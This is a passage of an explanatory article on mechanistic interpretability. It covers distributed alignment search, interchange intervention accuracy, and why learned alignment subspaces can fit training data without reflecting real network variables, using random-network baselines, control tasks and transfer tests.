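# Testing whether learned alignment subspaces in neural networks hold up outside the data they were trained on

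## What is a learned alignment subspace, and how is it scored?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs, in enough detail that a person could follow the steps. One common approach starts from a guess. A researcher writes down a small algorithm that would solve some task, then looks inside the network for parts that do the work of the algorithm's variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced a way of automating the search, called distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS uses training to find a set of directions in the network's internal activity that behaves like a chosen variable when the researcher swaps its contents between two inputs. That set of directions is the alignment subspace. ("Alignment" here means matching parts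 of a network to parts of an algorithm. It has no connection with aligning AI systems to human values.)

Training of this kind often succeeds on its own data, but that doesn't show whether the learned subspace reflects something about the network or only about the data. One way to find out is to test whether the swaps still work on other wordings, tasks or languages without retraining the subspace. What this test could show depends on exactly what DAS learns and what its score measures.

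### Activations, directions and subspaces

A language model splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words, numbers) and computes a list of numbers, called a hidden activation, for each token at every layer. Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, has 32 layers, and each of its hidden activations is a vector h with 4,096 entries, or a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

Single entries, or neurons, are poor units of analysis because one neuron can help represent several concepts. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the theory behind these methods, treats this as long established for both artificial and biological networks. Researchers therefore look at directions. A direction is a vector a of length 1, and the activation h's component along it is a·h, a weighted sum of its entries. A neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all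 the others are 0.

A set of k orthonormal directions, meaning perpendicular and of length 1, spans a k-dimensional subspace. These directions are the columns of a matrix A, and the k numbers Aᵀh are the contents of the subspace for one input.

### A high-level causal model of addition

The small algorithm also needs a precise form. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, includes two-digit addition as one of its tasks. The hypothesis is that a language model adds the way children learn to at school, by carrying the one. As a high-level causal model, this algorithm has a variable for each of the four input digits and a variable for the carry, which is 1 if the two units digits sum to ten or more and 0 otherwise. The units digit of the answer depends only on the units digits of the inputs. The rest of the answer is the sum of the tens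 digits and the carry. For 17 + 25, the units digits sum to 12, so the answer's units digit is 2 and the carry is 1. The tens digits and the carry sum to 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 42.

This is a causal model, rather than just a recipe for right answers, because we can set its variables by hand. If we set the carry to 0 while adding 17 and 25, the model makes a definite prediction, which is 32 instead of 42. A network that had memorised a table of sums would normally answer 42, just like a network that carries, so we couldn't distinguish the two by checking their ordinary answers. The difference is that only the carrying network has something inside it that could be changed to turn 42 into 32.

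### Swapping whole activations

An interchange intervention carries out the same edit on the network. It needs two inputs: the base, whose run the researcher edits, and the source, which supplies the new value. Mueller and colleagues illustrate it with the base 17 + 25 and the source 30 + 47. The steps are:

1. Run the network on the source and save the activation at one chosen layer and token.
2. Run the network on the base as far as that same layer and token.
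3. Overwrite the base activation with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual and read off the answer.
5. Make the corresponding edit in the causal model. The carry in 30 + 47 is 0, and 17 + 25 with a carry of 0 comes to 32.

If the network also answers 32, that is one piece of evidence that the chosen activation holds the carry. (Many papers call this operation activation patching. Geiger and colleagues, in the theory paper, would keep that phrase for any edit to a hidden vector, including adding noise or writing in zeros, and use "interchange intervention" for this specific one.)

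Swapping the whole activation changes every variable stored in it. If the researcher swaps the final token's activation at a late layer, where the answer is mostly determined, the network answers 77. This shows that the answer passes through that location, but not whether the network computes a carry. Mueller and colleagues had the same difficulty on a multiple-choice task, where they wanted to separate the position of the right answer from the answer token itself. Both variables are in the same vector, so a whole-vector swap changes both. With Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, whole-vector swaps aimed at the answer token matched the causal model's prediction 100% of the time at the best layer, but 61% on average over layers. DAS, which swaps only part of the vector, averaged 95%.

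### Swapping a subspace

To move one variable and leave the rest alone, the researcher replaces only the contents of the subspace:

h' = h_base + A Aᵀ(h_source − h_base)

The bracket is the difference between the source and base activations. Multiplying by Aᵀ measures how much of that difference lies along each direction in the subspace, and multiplying by A turns those measurements back into a vector with the original number of dimensions. Adding the result to the base replaces the base's component inside the subspace with the source's and leaves everything perpendicular to the subspace unchanged.

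For example, take two neurons and one direction, a = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. Let the base activation be (2, 1) and the source activation be (−1, −0.5).

- The base component along a is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.
- The source component along a is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × (−0.5) = −1.
- The component therefore has to fall by 3, so the edit adds −3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−1.8, −2.4).
- The new activation is (2 − 1.8, 1 − 2.4) = (0.2, −1.4).

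The edited activation (0.2, −1.4) has a component of 0.12 − 1.12 = −1 along a, which matches the source's value. Along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6), the base has a component of −1.6 + 0.6 = −1 and the edited activation has −0.16 − 0.84 = −1, so the edit left that component unchanged. Swapping the whole vector would have changed it to the source's value of 0.5. Both neurons' values changed, even though the edit changed the activation along only one direction.

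### Why swap, when one could just read?

An older technique that needs less computation is to train a classifier, called a probe, to predict the value of a concept from the activation. Recovering the carry from some layer with a probe does not prove that the network computes a carry there. As the theory paper by Geiger and colleagues points out, a successful probe does not guarantee that the activation plays any causal role in behaviour, because a network can contain information it doesn't use. The carry is also a function of the two units digits, so a flexible enough probe could compute it from an activation that stores only the digits.

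In the two-neuron example, a probe would show only that the component along a is 2 for one input and −1 for another. The swap also tests whether anything downstream depends on the difference. It is a more specific test than ablation, which wipes out part of an activation to see what breaks. Ablation can show that a component matters to the answer but not what it stores, whereas a swap of the carry has to produce 32 rather than just any wrong number.

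Mueller and colleagues report another argument for swaps from earlier work. Unlike edits that add noise or write in a constant, swaps only set a component to a value that it takes on some real input. This is true when the whole activation is swapped. When only a subspace is swapped, each part of the edited activation occurs on some real input, but the combination may not. The vector (0.2, −1.4), for example, is neither the base activation nor the source activation, and nothing in the formula guarantees that the network ever produces it without the edit.

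### Learning the subspace

We have not yet explained where A comes from. Before DAS, researchers searched by brute force over groups of neurons, and a toy network from Geiger and colleagues shows how that can miss a variable. The network takes two truth values, each coded as 0 or 1, and computes whether both are true. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. The network adds the values of the two neurons, subtracts 1.8, and outputs true if the result is positive. The causal model has one intermediate variable for each input.

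For the base (false, true) and the source (true, true), swapping the first variable should make the output true. Swapping only the first neuron combines 0.60 from the source with 0.94 from the base's second neuron, so the output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which counts as false. Rotating both hidden pairs back by 20 degrees, swapping the first coordinate, and rotating forward again gives 0.08, which counts as true. The network therefore encodes the variable along a direction that combines both neurons, and a test of the first neuron alone would wrongly reject the hypothesis.

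DAS finds the rotation by gradient descent, the same method of small corrective steps used to train networks. Each training example consists of a base, a source, the name of a variable to swap, and the answer that the causal model gives after the swap. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which Alpaca is asked to say yes only if a price falls between two bounds. The base has bounds of 2.50 and 7.50 dollars and a price of 1.50. The source has bounds of 3.50 and 8.50 and a price of 9.50. The variable is whether the price exceeds the lower bound, which is false for the base and true for the source. After the swap, the base price counts as above its lower bound. It is also below its upper bound, so the label is "Yes", although the correct answer to both original questions is "No".

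Write F_A(b, s) for the network's output on base b after a subspace swap from source s, and M_X(b, s) for the causal model's output on b with the variable X set to its value on s. The training loss is then

Loss(A) = Σ CE( F_A(b, s), M_X(b, s) ),

with the sum running over the training pairs. CE is cross-entropy, which here comes to minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the predicted answer. In the addition example, if the edited network gives 32 a probability of one half, the pair adds 0.69 to the loss. At one in a hundred it adds 4.6.

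Training changes only the alignment map, an orthogonal matrix R that rotates (and possibly reflects) the activation space. The network's weights and the causal model stay fixed. The error signal passes back through the network's later layers to adjust R. The swap rotates the activations, replaces the first k coordinates with those of the source, and rotates back. This is the same operation as the formula above, with the first k rows of R as the columns of A. If the causal model has several intermediate variables, each gets its own block of coordinates, and a single edit can draw on several sources.

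The definition requires only an invertible map, so using a rotation is a choice. Geiger and colleagues note that non-linear maps would also work, though researchers disagree about how much freedom to give the map.

The researcher still decides where to look, meaning which layer and which token, and in the original version also how many dimensions to give each variable. The number matters. Their first test was a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects are alike in the sense that both pairs match or both pairs differ. The causal model has one variable per pair, for whether the two objects in it are equal. In a hidden layer of 16 neurons, swaps matched the causal model 88% of the time with one dimension per variable, 97% with two, and 100% with eight. A subspace that is too small cannot hold the variable. One that is too large picks up other content, and when k equals the size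 of the whole layer, A Aᵀ is the identity matrix and the edit is a whole-vector swap again. (With eight dimensions for each of two variables, the two subspaces already fill that 16-neuron layer between them.)

### Boundless DAS

Trying every subspace size is feasible for 16 neurons. For a representation with 1,024 dimensions, it would in principle take 1,024 training runs, so in practice people try a few sizes and may miss the best one. Wu and colleagues replaced this search with Boundless DAS, which learns the size along with the rotation.

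The trick is to make the edge of the subspace soft. Each variable gets a lower boundary l and an upper boundary u among the rotated coordinates, and coordinate i gets a mask value

m_i = σ((i − l)/β) · σ((u − i)/β),

where σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. In place of a clean replacement, the edited coordinate is a blend: (1 − m_i) times the base value plus m_i times the source value. Because m_i varies smoothly with l and u, gradient descent can move the boundaries.

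The temperature β controls how blurred the edge is, and Wu and colleagues lowered it from 50 to 0.1 over training. If the boundaries are 0 and 400, coordinate 450 lies outside them but still takes about 27% of its value from the source at β = 50. At β = 0.1, that share is effectively zero. For the final evaluation, they rounded every mask value to 0 or 1, so they scored an ordinary subspace swap.

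For Alpaca, the rotation alone has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or 16.8 million learned numbers. In some of a sample of 100 training runs, the boundaries shrank to zero, which Wu and colleagues interpreted as a failure to find any significant causal role at that layer and token. In the others, each variable ended up with 5 to 10% of the space, and accuracy held steady as the subspace shrank. This is reassuring about the subspace's size, but for Alpaca it still means about 200 to 400 directions, which is a lot for one true-or-false variable.

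### Interchange intervention accuracy

The standard score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the causal model predicts. Over n pairs of base and source,

IIA = (1/n) Σ 1[ F_A(b, s) = M_X(b, s) ],

where the bracket counts 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. F_A now stands for the network's actual answer and no longer for its probabilities. If 900 of 1,000 swaps come out as predicted, IIA is 0.90.

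A raw IIA is hard to interpret without knowing what a useless subspace would score. Two random sums have the same carry about half the time. Swapping the carry should not change the answer for those pairs, so an edit that does nothing gets a perfect score on them. Mueller and colleagues therefore made only half of their pairs random. In the rest, such as the base 17 + 75 with the source 11 + 71, swapping the carry has to change the answer, here from 92 to 82.

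Wu and colleagues used random rotations as a baseline for their scores. At one layer and token in Alpaca, replacing the learned rotation with a random one cut IIA from 0.83 to 0.53 for a causal model with two variables, one for each price bound. The baseline was about 0.50 for the causal models that check bounds, and about 0.60 for two rivals, one built on the midpoint of the price range and one that stores the whole range as a single variable. The rivals' best scores, 0.70 and 0.72, are therefore only about 0.1 above their baseline.

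Task accuracy also sets a rough ceiling on IIA, because a network that gets a task wrong on its own will often get it wrong after a swap. Alpaca answered 85% of the price questions correctly, and the best IIA was 0.90 for the model that checks only the lower bound and 0.86 for the one that checks both. IIA can slightly exceed task accuracy, as it does here, when a swap happens to put the network into a better state. Mueller and colleagues avoid this problem by dropping every pair in which the network answers either input wrongly.

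The carry variable scores poorly on this measure. In the 2025 benchmark, DAS reached an IIA of 65% at the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B, a Meta model that adds two-digit numbers correctly 96% of the time. In Gemma-2 2B, it reached 35%, which Mueller and colleagues count as chance. They acknowledge that these models may have no carry variable, or may store one in a form that no flat subspace captures. The carry variable illustrates the method clearly, but these results make it doubtful that it describes how either model adds.

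### What a held-out split varies

The formula for IIA doesn't specify which pairs to average over. The theory paper by Geiger and colleagues defines IIA as an expected value under a probability distribution over interventions, and the researcher picks the distribution. A subspace therefore has an IIA only relative to a particular set of prompts and a way of pairing them.

Papers differ on whether to score alignments on new examples. The tables in the original DAS paper give IIA on the training data, taking the best of three runs. Wu and colleagues trained on 20,000 examples and tested on another 1,000. They also reported the best of three runs, reasoning that gradient descent can get stuck before reaching the best available alignment.

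Those 1,000 examples are an ordinary held-out split, also called an in-distribution test. Their prices and bounds are new, but nearly everything else is the same as in training, including the sentence around the numbers, the range the numbers come from, the limits on how far apart the bounds can be, the answer words "Yes" and "No", and the rule for pairing bases with sources. The split can detect memorisation. With 16.8 million adjustable numbers and 20,000 examples, a rotation might simply memorise its training pairs, but it would then do badly on new prices. The split can't detect a subspace that relies on something the training and test examples all share, such as the wording of the instruction.

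Some splits are stricter than others. The addition task of Mueller and colleagues uses the same six phrasings for every pair of numbers, so a test question is likely to use a phrasing already seen in training. For another task, which asks a model to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", they built the splits from separate sets of sentence templates, names, places and objects. The task and the relation between base and source are still the same across these splits. A different kind of test changes the instruction itself or puts unrelated text in front of it, and Wu and colleagues ran some early tests of this kind on Alpaca.

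## Why is a high score on the training distribution not enough?

An in-distribution test checks whether an alignment map works on new examples of the kind it was trained on. A high score doesn't prove that the map found something in the network, because the map is itself a trained function, and a flexible enough map can carry out the algorithm by itself. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with no limit on the map, a perfect alignment exists between practically any network and any algorithm for the task it solves. They also trained maps on language models with random weights, and these maps scored almost perfectly on test sentences that were absent from the training data.

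### A perfect alignment always exists

The theorem concerns alignment maps in the broadest sense. The map can be any invertible function of a layer's activations, and the swap works as in DAS. Sutter and colleagues make five assumptions:

- The inputs are countable, which means that one could write them in a list, even an endless one. All finite strings of text qualify, and so do all digital images of a given size.
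- No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
- Every answer is reachable from every layer. For each possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the remaining layers give that answer, without a tie.
- The network is large enough for the algorithm. Each variable can have a neuron to itself, in the order in which the algorithm computes the variables, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
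- The network solves the task when nobody edits it.

Under these assumptions, each layer has a map for which every swap produces the algorithm's answer, so IIA is 100%. None of the assumptions concerns how the network solves the task. They are also fairly mild for language models. For instance, Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) with random weights keeps all information about its input with probability 1, ignoring rounding. The assumption about reachable answers can fail in theory when a model has a large vocabulary, but they cite earlier work suggesting that this is rare in practice.

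The proof builds the map layer by layer, and the result is essentially a lookup table. We can see how in the earlier carry example, with 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source. We'll assume the map outputs just two coordinates, one for the carry and one spare.

1. Give every input an ID number and let the map write it into both coordinates. Say 17 + 25 becomes (0.3, 0.3) and 30 + 47 becomes (0.8, 0.8). We can't run out of IDs, because there are more real numbers than inputs. The carry coordinate now identifies the whole input, so it also determines the carry.
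2. Swap the carry coordinate, which gives (0.8, 0.3). No input produces this pair by itself, because the two coordinates always match in an unedited run.
3. The pair identifies both the base and the source. It therefore determines what the causal model would answer, which is 32.
4. The inverse map has to turn (0.8, 0.3) back into an activation. Since no real input uses this pair, we can choose any unused activation from which the remaining layers answer 32. The third assumption guarantees that one exists. Small changes to an activation make only small changes to the output, so there is a whole region of activations with the same answer, and each pair can have its own. This keeps the map invertible.

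In this construction, the table contains the answer and the network only has to output it, so the network doesn't need to compute a carry. The same construction works for any other method of adding two numbers, including methods that no network would plausibly learn.

Sutter and colleagues call this "a form of extreme overfitting", because the map needs perfect information about the activations and everything the later layers do with them. The entry for one pair of sums gives no information about the entry for any other pair. The theorem guarantees only that the table exists, not that gradient descent could find it from limited data or that a learned map would work on new inputs. We might therefore hope that an ordinary held-out split would catch the problem.

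### Untrained networks can score well

Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map in experiments. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are, and a search picks the best group of neurons to swap. The linear map is an orthogonal matrix, as in DAS. The non-linear map is a reversible residual network, or RevNet, a small neural network designed to run backwards exactly. Adding layers or widening them makes it more powerful.

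Their main task was hierarchical equality, from the original DAS paper, in which the output is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both pairs. Each object is a vector of four numbers. The networks had three layers of 16 neurons and were over 99% accurate after training. They tested a causal model with one equality variable per pair, one with an equality variable for the first pair only, and one that copies the first vector and does all the comparing at the end.

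With linear maps, IIA for the two models that store equalities dropped substantially in the third layer. A researcher would normally take this drop to show where in the network the variables are. With the non-linear map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer.

They then ran the search on networks with random weights. In the best of five runs, with swaps in the first layer, the most complex map reached over 80% IIA for the causal model with two equality variables, where guessing would score about 50%. The theorem doesn't cover this case, since an untrained network doesn't solve the task. But IIA is an average over edited runs, so wrong answers on unedited ones don't lower it. Task accuracy normally puts a rough ceiling on IIA, but that ceiling doesn't apply when the map is this flexible.

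This score was on held-out examples, and the inputs are random decimals that practically never repeat, so memorised pairs can't explain it. The simplest explanation is that the map learned to compare the vectors. A random layer scrambles its input but keeps most of the information. A RevNet could learn to unscramble it, work out which vectors are equal, and choose an activation that makes the network output the right answer. This general rule would work on new examples, but it would be in the map rather than in the network. Sutter and colleagues observe that their maps generalise to unseen test data but leave the reason as an open question.

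For the causal model that copies the first vector, by contrast, IIA stayed around 50% with all three kinds of map, which looks like a counterexample to the theorem. In a follow-up, the RevNet reached over 99% on its own training set when that set had 1,000 swaps, but with 1,280,000 swaps it could not get above 55% even on the training set. No two of 1,280,000 activations were identical, so the network had apparently not lost the information. The paper concluded that the RevNet was too small to represent the required function. A thousand examples are few enough for it to memorise. A held-out split or more data is a good defence against memorisation, but not against a map that learns the task.

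### Perfect scores on random language models

The larger experiment used indirect object identification, the Mary and John sentence-completion task from the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. The model has to name the person who receives something. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar" followed by "Kristi gave it to", it should answer "Juana".

The causal model has one variable, the order of the names. A is the first person mentioned and B is the second. If A is the giver, the names run A, B, A and the answer is B. If B is the giver, they run A, B, B and the answer is A. The mango sentence has the order A, B, B, so if we swap in the order A, B, A from another sentence, the model should answer "Kristi". The score compares only the two names in the base sentence, so guessing also scores about 50% here.

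Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Pythia is a family of open language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. The swaps replaced half of the mapped coordinates at the middle layer, and the researchers trained each map for two passes over a million swaps.

Only the two larger models learned the task, but the non-linear map aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of all four sizes. The fully trained 31M and 70M models had lower IIA than their random counterparts, perhaps because small models' activations bunch together late in training, which makes the information harder to extract. This drop is hard to reconcile with the idea that IIA measures what a network has learned.

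The 410M model began to solve the task around training step 3,000. With an eight-layer RevNet, IIA was nearly perfect at every checkpoint, including step 0. RevNets with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. The linear map came close to perfect only on the fully trained model, and its score followed the model's own accuracy fairly closely. The scores of less powerful maps therefore depended more on what the network could do.

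The pattern mostly held in a repeat of the experiment on five 410M models trained from different random seeds. One never learned the task. Another learned it but had a low IIA even with a complex map, which the paper attributes to poor training of the map.

### Unfamiliar names

In these experiments, no sentence appeared in both the training set and the test set, but names could. A map could be trained on one sentence about Juana and tested on another. In an appendix, Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment with no names shared between the two sets. They trained linear and non-linear maps on a randomly initialised copy of the 410M model and on the fully trained one, with swaps at layer 12.

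On the random copy, even the non-linear map now failed, with low IIA on the test set. On the trained model, the non-linear map still aligned perfectly, and the linear map scored reasonably high.

| Non-linear map on Pythia-410M | Test sentences new, names may recur | Test names all new |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Near-perfect IIA | No alignment found |
| Fully trained | Near-perfect IIA | Perfect IIA |

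The main text summarises this more briefly as the learned map failing to generalise to new names, which could wrongly suggest that the non-linear map failed on the trained model too. The appendix is more encouraging for anyone who wants to use such tests, because changing the names distinguished a network that had learned the task from one that had learned nothing, which the ordinary split had not done.

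It also explains how the paper can state elsewhere that its maps generalise to unseen test data. They do generalise to new sentences, as long as the names are familiar.

Sutter and colleagues suggest that success on the random model may depend on seeing the same names in training and testing, but they don't investigate how. One plausible explanation is that a random model's vector for "Juana" has no systematic relation to its vectors for other names. A map trained without "Juana" therefore has no basis for detecting when the name is repeated, or for finding the activation that would make the model output it. A trained model processes different names in similar ways to some extent, so what the map learns from one set of names can carry over to another.

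This result comes from one comparison, on one task, at one layer of a small model. It shows only that the trained model has some structure that applies across names. An algorithm other than the one about name order might also have passed, but no alternative was tested under the new split.

### What a restriction to rotations buys

If powerful maps cause the problem, an obvious remedy is to use weak ones, such as rotations. A rotation can only choose directions, so it cannot test whether two vectors are equal or look up an answer in a table. Everything after the swap happens in the network's own layers. A high IIA is therefore better evidence when it comes from a rotation than from a RevNet.

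Sutter and colleagues have a good test of this, because it uses networks for which we know the right answer. The task has six vectors in three pairs. The output is true if the first and second pairs both match, or if the second and third pairs both match. There are two natural ways to compute it:

- And-Or-And checks "first and second" and "second and third" separately, then asks whether either is true.
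- And-Or checks whether the second pair matches, checks whether at least one of the others does, and asks whether both are true.

The two algorithms always give the same output, so ordinary behaviour cannot distinguish them, but swaps can because the algorithms use different intermediate variables. The researchers trained one network to carry the And-Or-And variables in its second layer and another to carry the And-Or variables there. They then froze both networks and looked for each algorithm in each one.

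| Algorithm built into the network | IIA for that algorithm, linear map | IIA for the rival, linear map | IIA for either, non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | Perfect | About 0.75 | Almost no difference between them |
| And-Or | Perfect | About 0.65 | Perfect |

The linear map identified the right algorithm both times. With the non-linear map, the difference between the algorithms' scores almost disappeared, so we could no longer use IIA to determine which one the network was running. The output should change in half of the swaps, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. With the linear map, an algorithm known to be wrong still reached 0.65 or 0.75. A score in that range is therefore weak evidence even with a rotation, although it is well above chance.

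The restriction also has a drawback, because it relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that the network stores the variable in a flat subspace. Much of the field makes this assumption, but there is evidence that it doesn't always hold. Sutter and colleagues cite, among other work, a study of recurrent networks that use non-linear representations to store sequences. A rotation will miss a variable stored this way, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use it.

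The dilemma in the paper's title is that a weak map can miss real variables, while a powerful one finds variables that the network doesn't use, and there is no principled way to choose a level of power in between. Researchers studying probes had already faced the same problem. They proposed measuring how much a probe could memorise, or plotting its accuracy against its complexity, but didn't settle on one answer. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case. They find it natural to trust the linear map more, because its score followed the 410M model's performance, but they say they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument. They also note that the linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that a linear map may also "learn the task" to some degree.

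### Baselines for linear maps

A rotation's score needs a baseline. The easiest to compute is the score of a random subspace, which Wu and colleagues used for Alpaca. But DAS searches for directions that produce the desired outputs, while a random subspace isn't optimised at all, so DAS would often score higher even if there were no variable to find.

A stricter comparison is to run the same search where there should be nothing to find. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) did this in *CausalGym* for 29 grammatical tasks in English, using Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one task, the base is "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", and the source is "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". Swapping a single direction should turn "is" into "are". For each task, they trained on 400 examples and tested on another 100.

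They scored the swaps by log odds-ratio rather than IIA. The log odds-ratio is the logarithm of the factor by which a swap multiplies the odds of the source's continuation against the base's, so 0 means no effect. For each layer, they took the score at the most effective position in the sentence, then averaged these scores over layers.

The control task keeps the inputs but replaces the output words with arbitrary ones. For example, if the real task is to choose between "he" and "she" based on a noun's gender, the method must make the model say "dog" instead of "he" and "give" instead of "she". No mechanism in the model should connect a noun's gender to those words, so any effect on the control task comes from the search's power to fit arbitrary outputs. Arora and colleagues subtract this effect from the effect on the real task and call the difference selectivity, following earlier work on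 probes.

| Model | DAS: effect | DAS: selectivity | Probe: effect | Probe: selectivity | Random direction: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 3.94 | 1.84 | 1.16 | 1.38 | 0.03 |
| Pythia-160M | 7.93 | 2.93 | 3.13 | 3.27 | 0.02 |
| Pythia-1B | 10.74 | 3.34 | 3.66 | 4.24 | 0.03 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 9.95 | 2.48 | 3.42 | 3.79 | 0.01 |

Measured against a random direction, DAS had by far the largest effect in every model, but most of this effect also appeared on the control's arbitrary words. In the 1B model, DAS had an effect of 10.74 and a selectivity of 3.34, so it must have scored at least 7.4 on the arbitrary words. From 160M parameters upwards, DAS was less selective than a simple linear probe, which had no access to the model's outputs during training. Arora and colleagues conclude that access to these outputs accounts for much of DAS's advantage.

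These alignment subspaces are single directions, the most restricted kind. The test examples were also new, so the control scores do not come from memorised sentences. A single direction can evidently link a difference between inputs to an unrelated output.

The remaining baseline is an untrained network. Arora and colleagues followed two of their tasks through the training of the 1B model and found that DAS already had an effect at initialisation. They also report that Wu and colleagues had earlier found a substantial effect on a random model with a variant of DAS. These effects are weaker than the perfect scores of the RevNets, but they show that restricting the alignment map to rotations does not guarantee that an effect reflects something the model has learned.

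A poor result on these baselines doesn't show that a particular subspace is spurious. DAS could find a direction that the model really uses for "is" and "are" and also be able to make the model output "dog" and "give". The control task measures how easily DAS succeeds when there is no mechanism to find, and therefore how strongly its success supports the existence of one.

### The dead salmon

One way to check an analysis is to run it on something that can't have the property it looks for. In a famous 2009 example, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain that predicted the emotional content of the pictures. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look significant by chance.

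*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has the same weakness, in a form that is harder to repair. Its simplest example uses BERT, an older language model, with random weights. The model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and a probe then predicted from its activations whether each sentence was positive or negative. In cross-validation, the probe did better than chance on sentences held out from its training. A random network still gives different words different vectors, so the probe can presumably succeed by picking up on the words that reviewers use, which tells us nothing about what the network computes.

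The paper's basic recommendation is to treat a randomised network as a null hypothesis, which means applying exactly the same method to a network with the same architecture but random weights and comparing the result with the one from the trained network. If the search typically reaches an IIA of 0.88 on randomised copies, training explains almost none of a 0.90 score on the trained network, even when chance is 0.50. The non-linear maps on Pythia-410M pass this comparison when the test names are new, but fail it when names recur, because the trained and random models then both score almost perfectly.

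But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this "a low bar". A subspace that passes depends on something the network learned, but that may not be the hypothesised variable. The paper therefore also suggests more specific comparisons, such as resetting only one block of the network or using a checkpoint from partway through training. The And-Or experiment amounts to a harder comparison still, since the network had learned the task perfectly but with the other algorithm.

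The deeper problem, on this account, is non-identifiability, meaning that several incompatible explanations fit the same data equally well. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because they all fit that too. The explanations can still differ on other kinds of input, and which one a researcher finds depends on incidental choices such as the dataset and optimiser settings. A larger space of possible explanations makes it more likely that a spurious one fits.

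*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two sources of this problem. The first is underspecification, where the method allows so many explanations that the data can't single one out. The remedy is to allow fewer, for example by restricting alignment maps to rotations. The second is overdetermination, where the network contains several pathways that are each sufficient to produce the behaviour, so intervening on any of them can look like a success. The paper regards overdetermination as the main difficulty for causal methods, including interchange interventions. A smaller class of maps won't remove it, because the extra pathways are in the network. The paper instead proposes to test the network with more varied queries, usually through more targeted interventions. The new names in the Pythia experiment were one such query, and they exposed a problem with the fit that a million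 swaps with familiar names had not.

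## Why should a real variable survive a change of context, and how is transfer measured?

The experiment with new names was a small transfer test. A transfer test takes a learned subspace, applies it without retraining to inputs generated in a different way, and scores the swaps there. It can separate genuine variables from task-specific fits only if the two should behave differently on such inputs. (A genuine variable is a subspace whose content the model itself computes and uses in normal operation. A task-specific fit is a subspace that scores well because training optimised it on one dataset.)

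### The argument

The case for expecting a difference runs as follows:

1. The model computes a genuine variable by some mechanism of its own, and later parts of the model read it.
2. That mechanism also runs on inputs unlike the ones used to train the subspace.
3. A subspace that captures the variable should therefore work on those inputs too, unchanged.
4. A task-specific fit has no such reason to work there.

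A genuine variable is by definition one that the model computes and reads, but whether a particular subspace meets that definition has to be tested empirically. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a fuller definition taken from earlier philosophical work. A part of a system represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform the task, and the part can get the property wrong. A probe can establish only the first condition, and even a successful swap shows only that the model responds to the subspace's contents when someone edits them.

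Whether the mechanism runs outside the training set is also an empirical question. The reason to expect that it does is that one general procedure takes less storage than many special ones. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work in which networks learn in line with principles of compression, and "suggestive evidence" that networks start to generalise when algorithmic solutions replace memorised ones. But a network need not reuse a mechanism. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports that transformers handled unfamiliar tasks in a subspace nearly perpendicular to the one they used for tasks common in training.

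Even if the mechanism runs in a new context, the subspace works unchanged only if the variable is still encoded in the same directions and later layers still read it correctly. The directions can change between domains. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026), one component could replace its counterpart in another domain once the two domains' subspaces were aligned.

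A network can also fail to read a variable correctly after computing it. Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024), in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, trained small transformers to infer a hidden quantity from examples, such as the weights of a linear function, and apply it to a new query. A bottleneck forced the network to summarise the examples without seeing the query. The summary often contained the right quantity, but on regression tasks the predictions got much worse when the queries came from a distribution three times as wide. Supplying the true prediction function significantly improved the results. In a network like this, a swap in the bottleneck could move a real variable and still produce a wrong answer.

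A task-specific fit will probably, but not certainly, fail in a new context. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) relies on this expectation to defend a DAS subspace against the charge of overfitting. The subspace transferred across types of mental space (a linguists' term for a situation set up by what someone says, such as a belief or a hypothetical), which would be unlikely if it were overfit. However, an overfit subspace can also transfer if the new inputs share whatever it exploited.

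A transfer test that genuine variables usually pass is of little use if task-specific fits usually pass it too. Nobody has measured the real pass rates, but invented ones can illustrate this. If 80% of genuine variables and 20% of task-specific fits pass, a pass multiplies the odds that a subspace is genuine by 4, and a failure divides them by 4. If 60% of the fits pass instead, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.33, while a failure still halves them.

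### Implementing an algorithm and explaining behaviour

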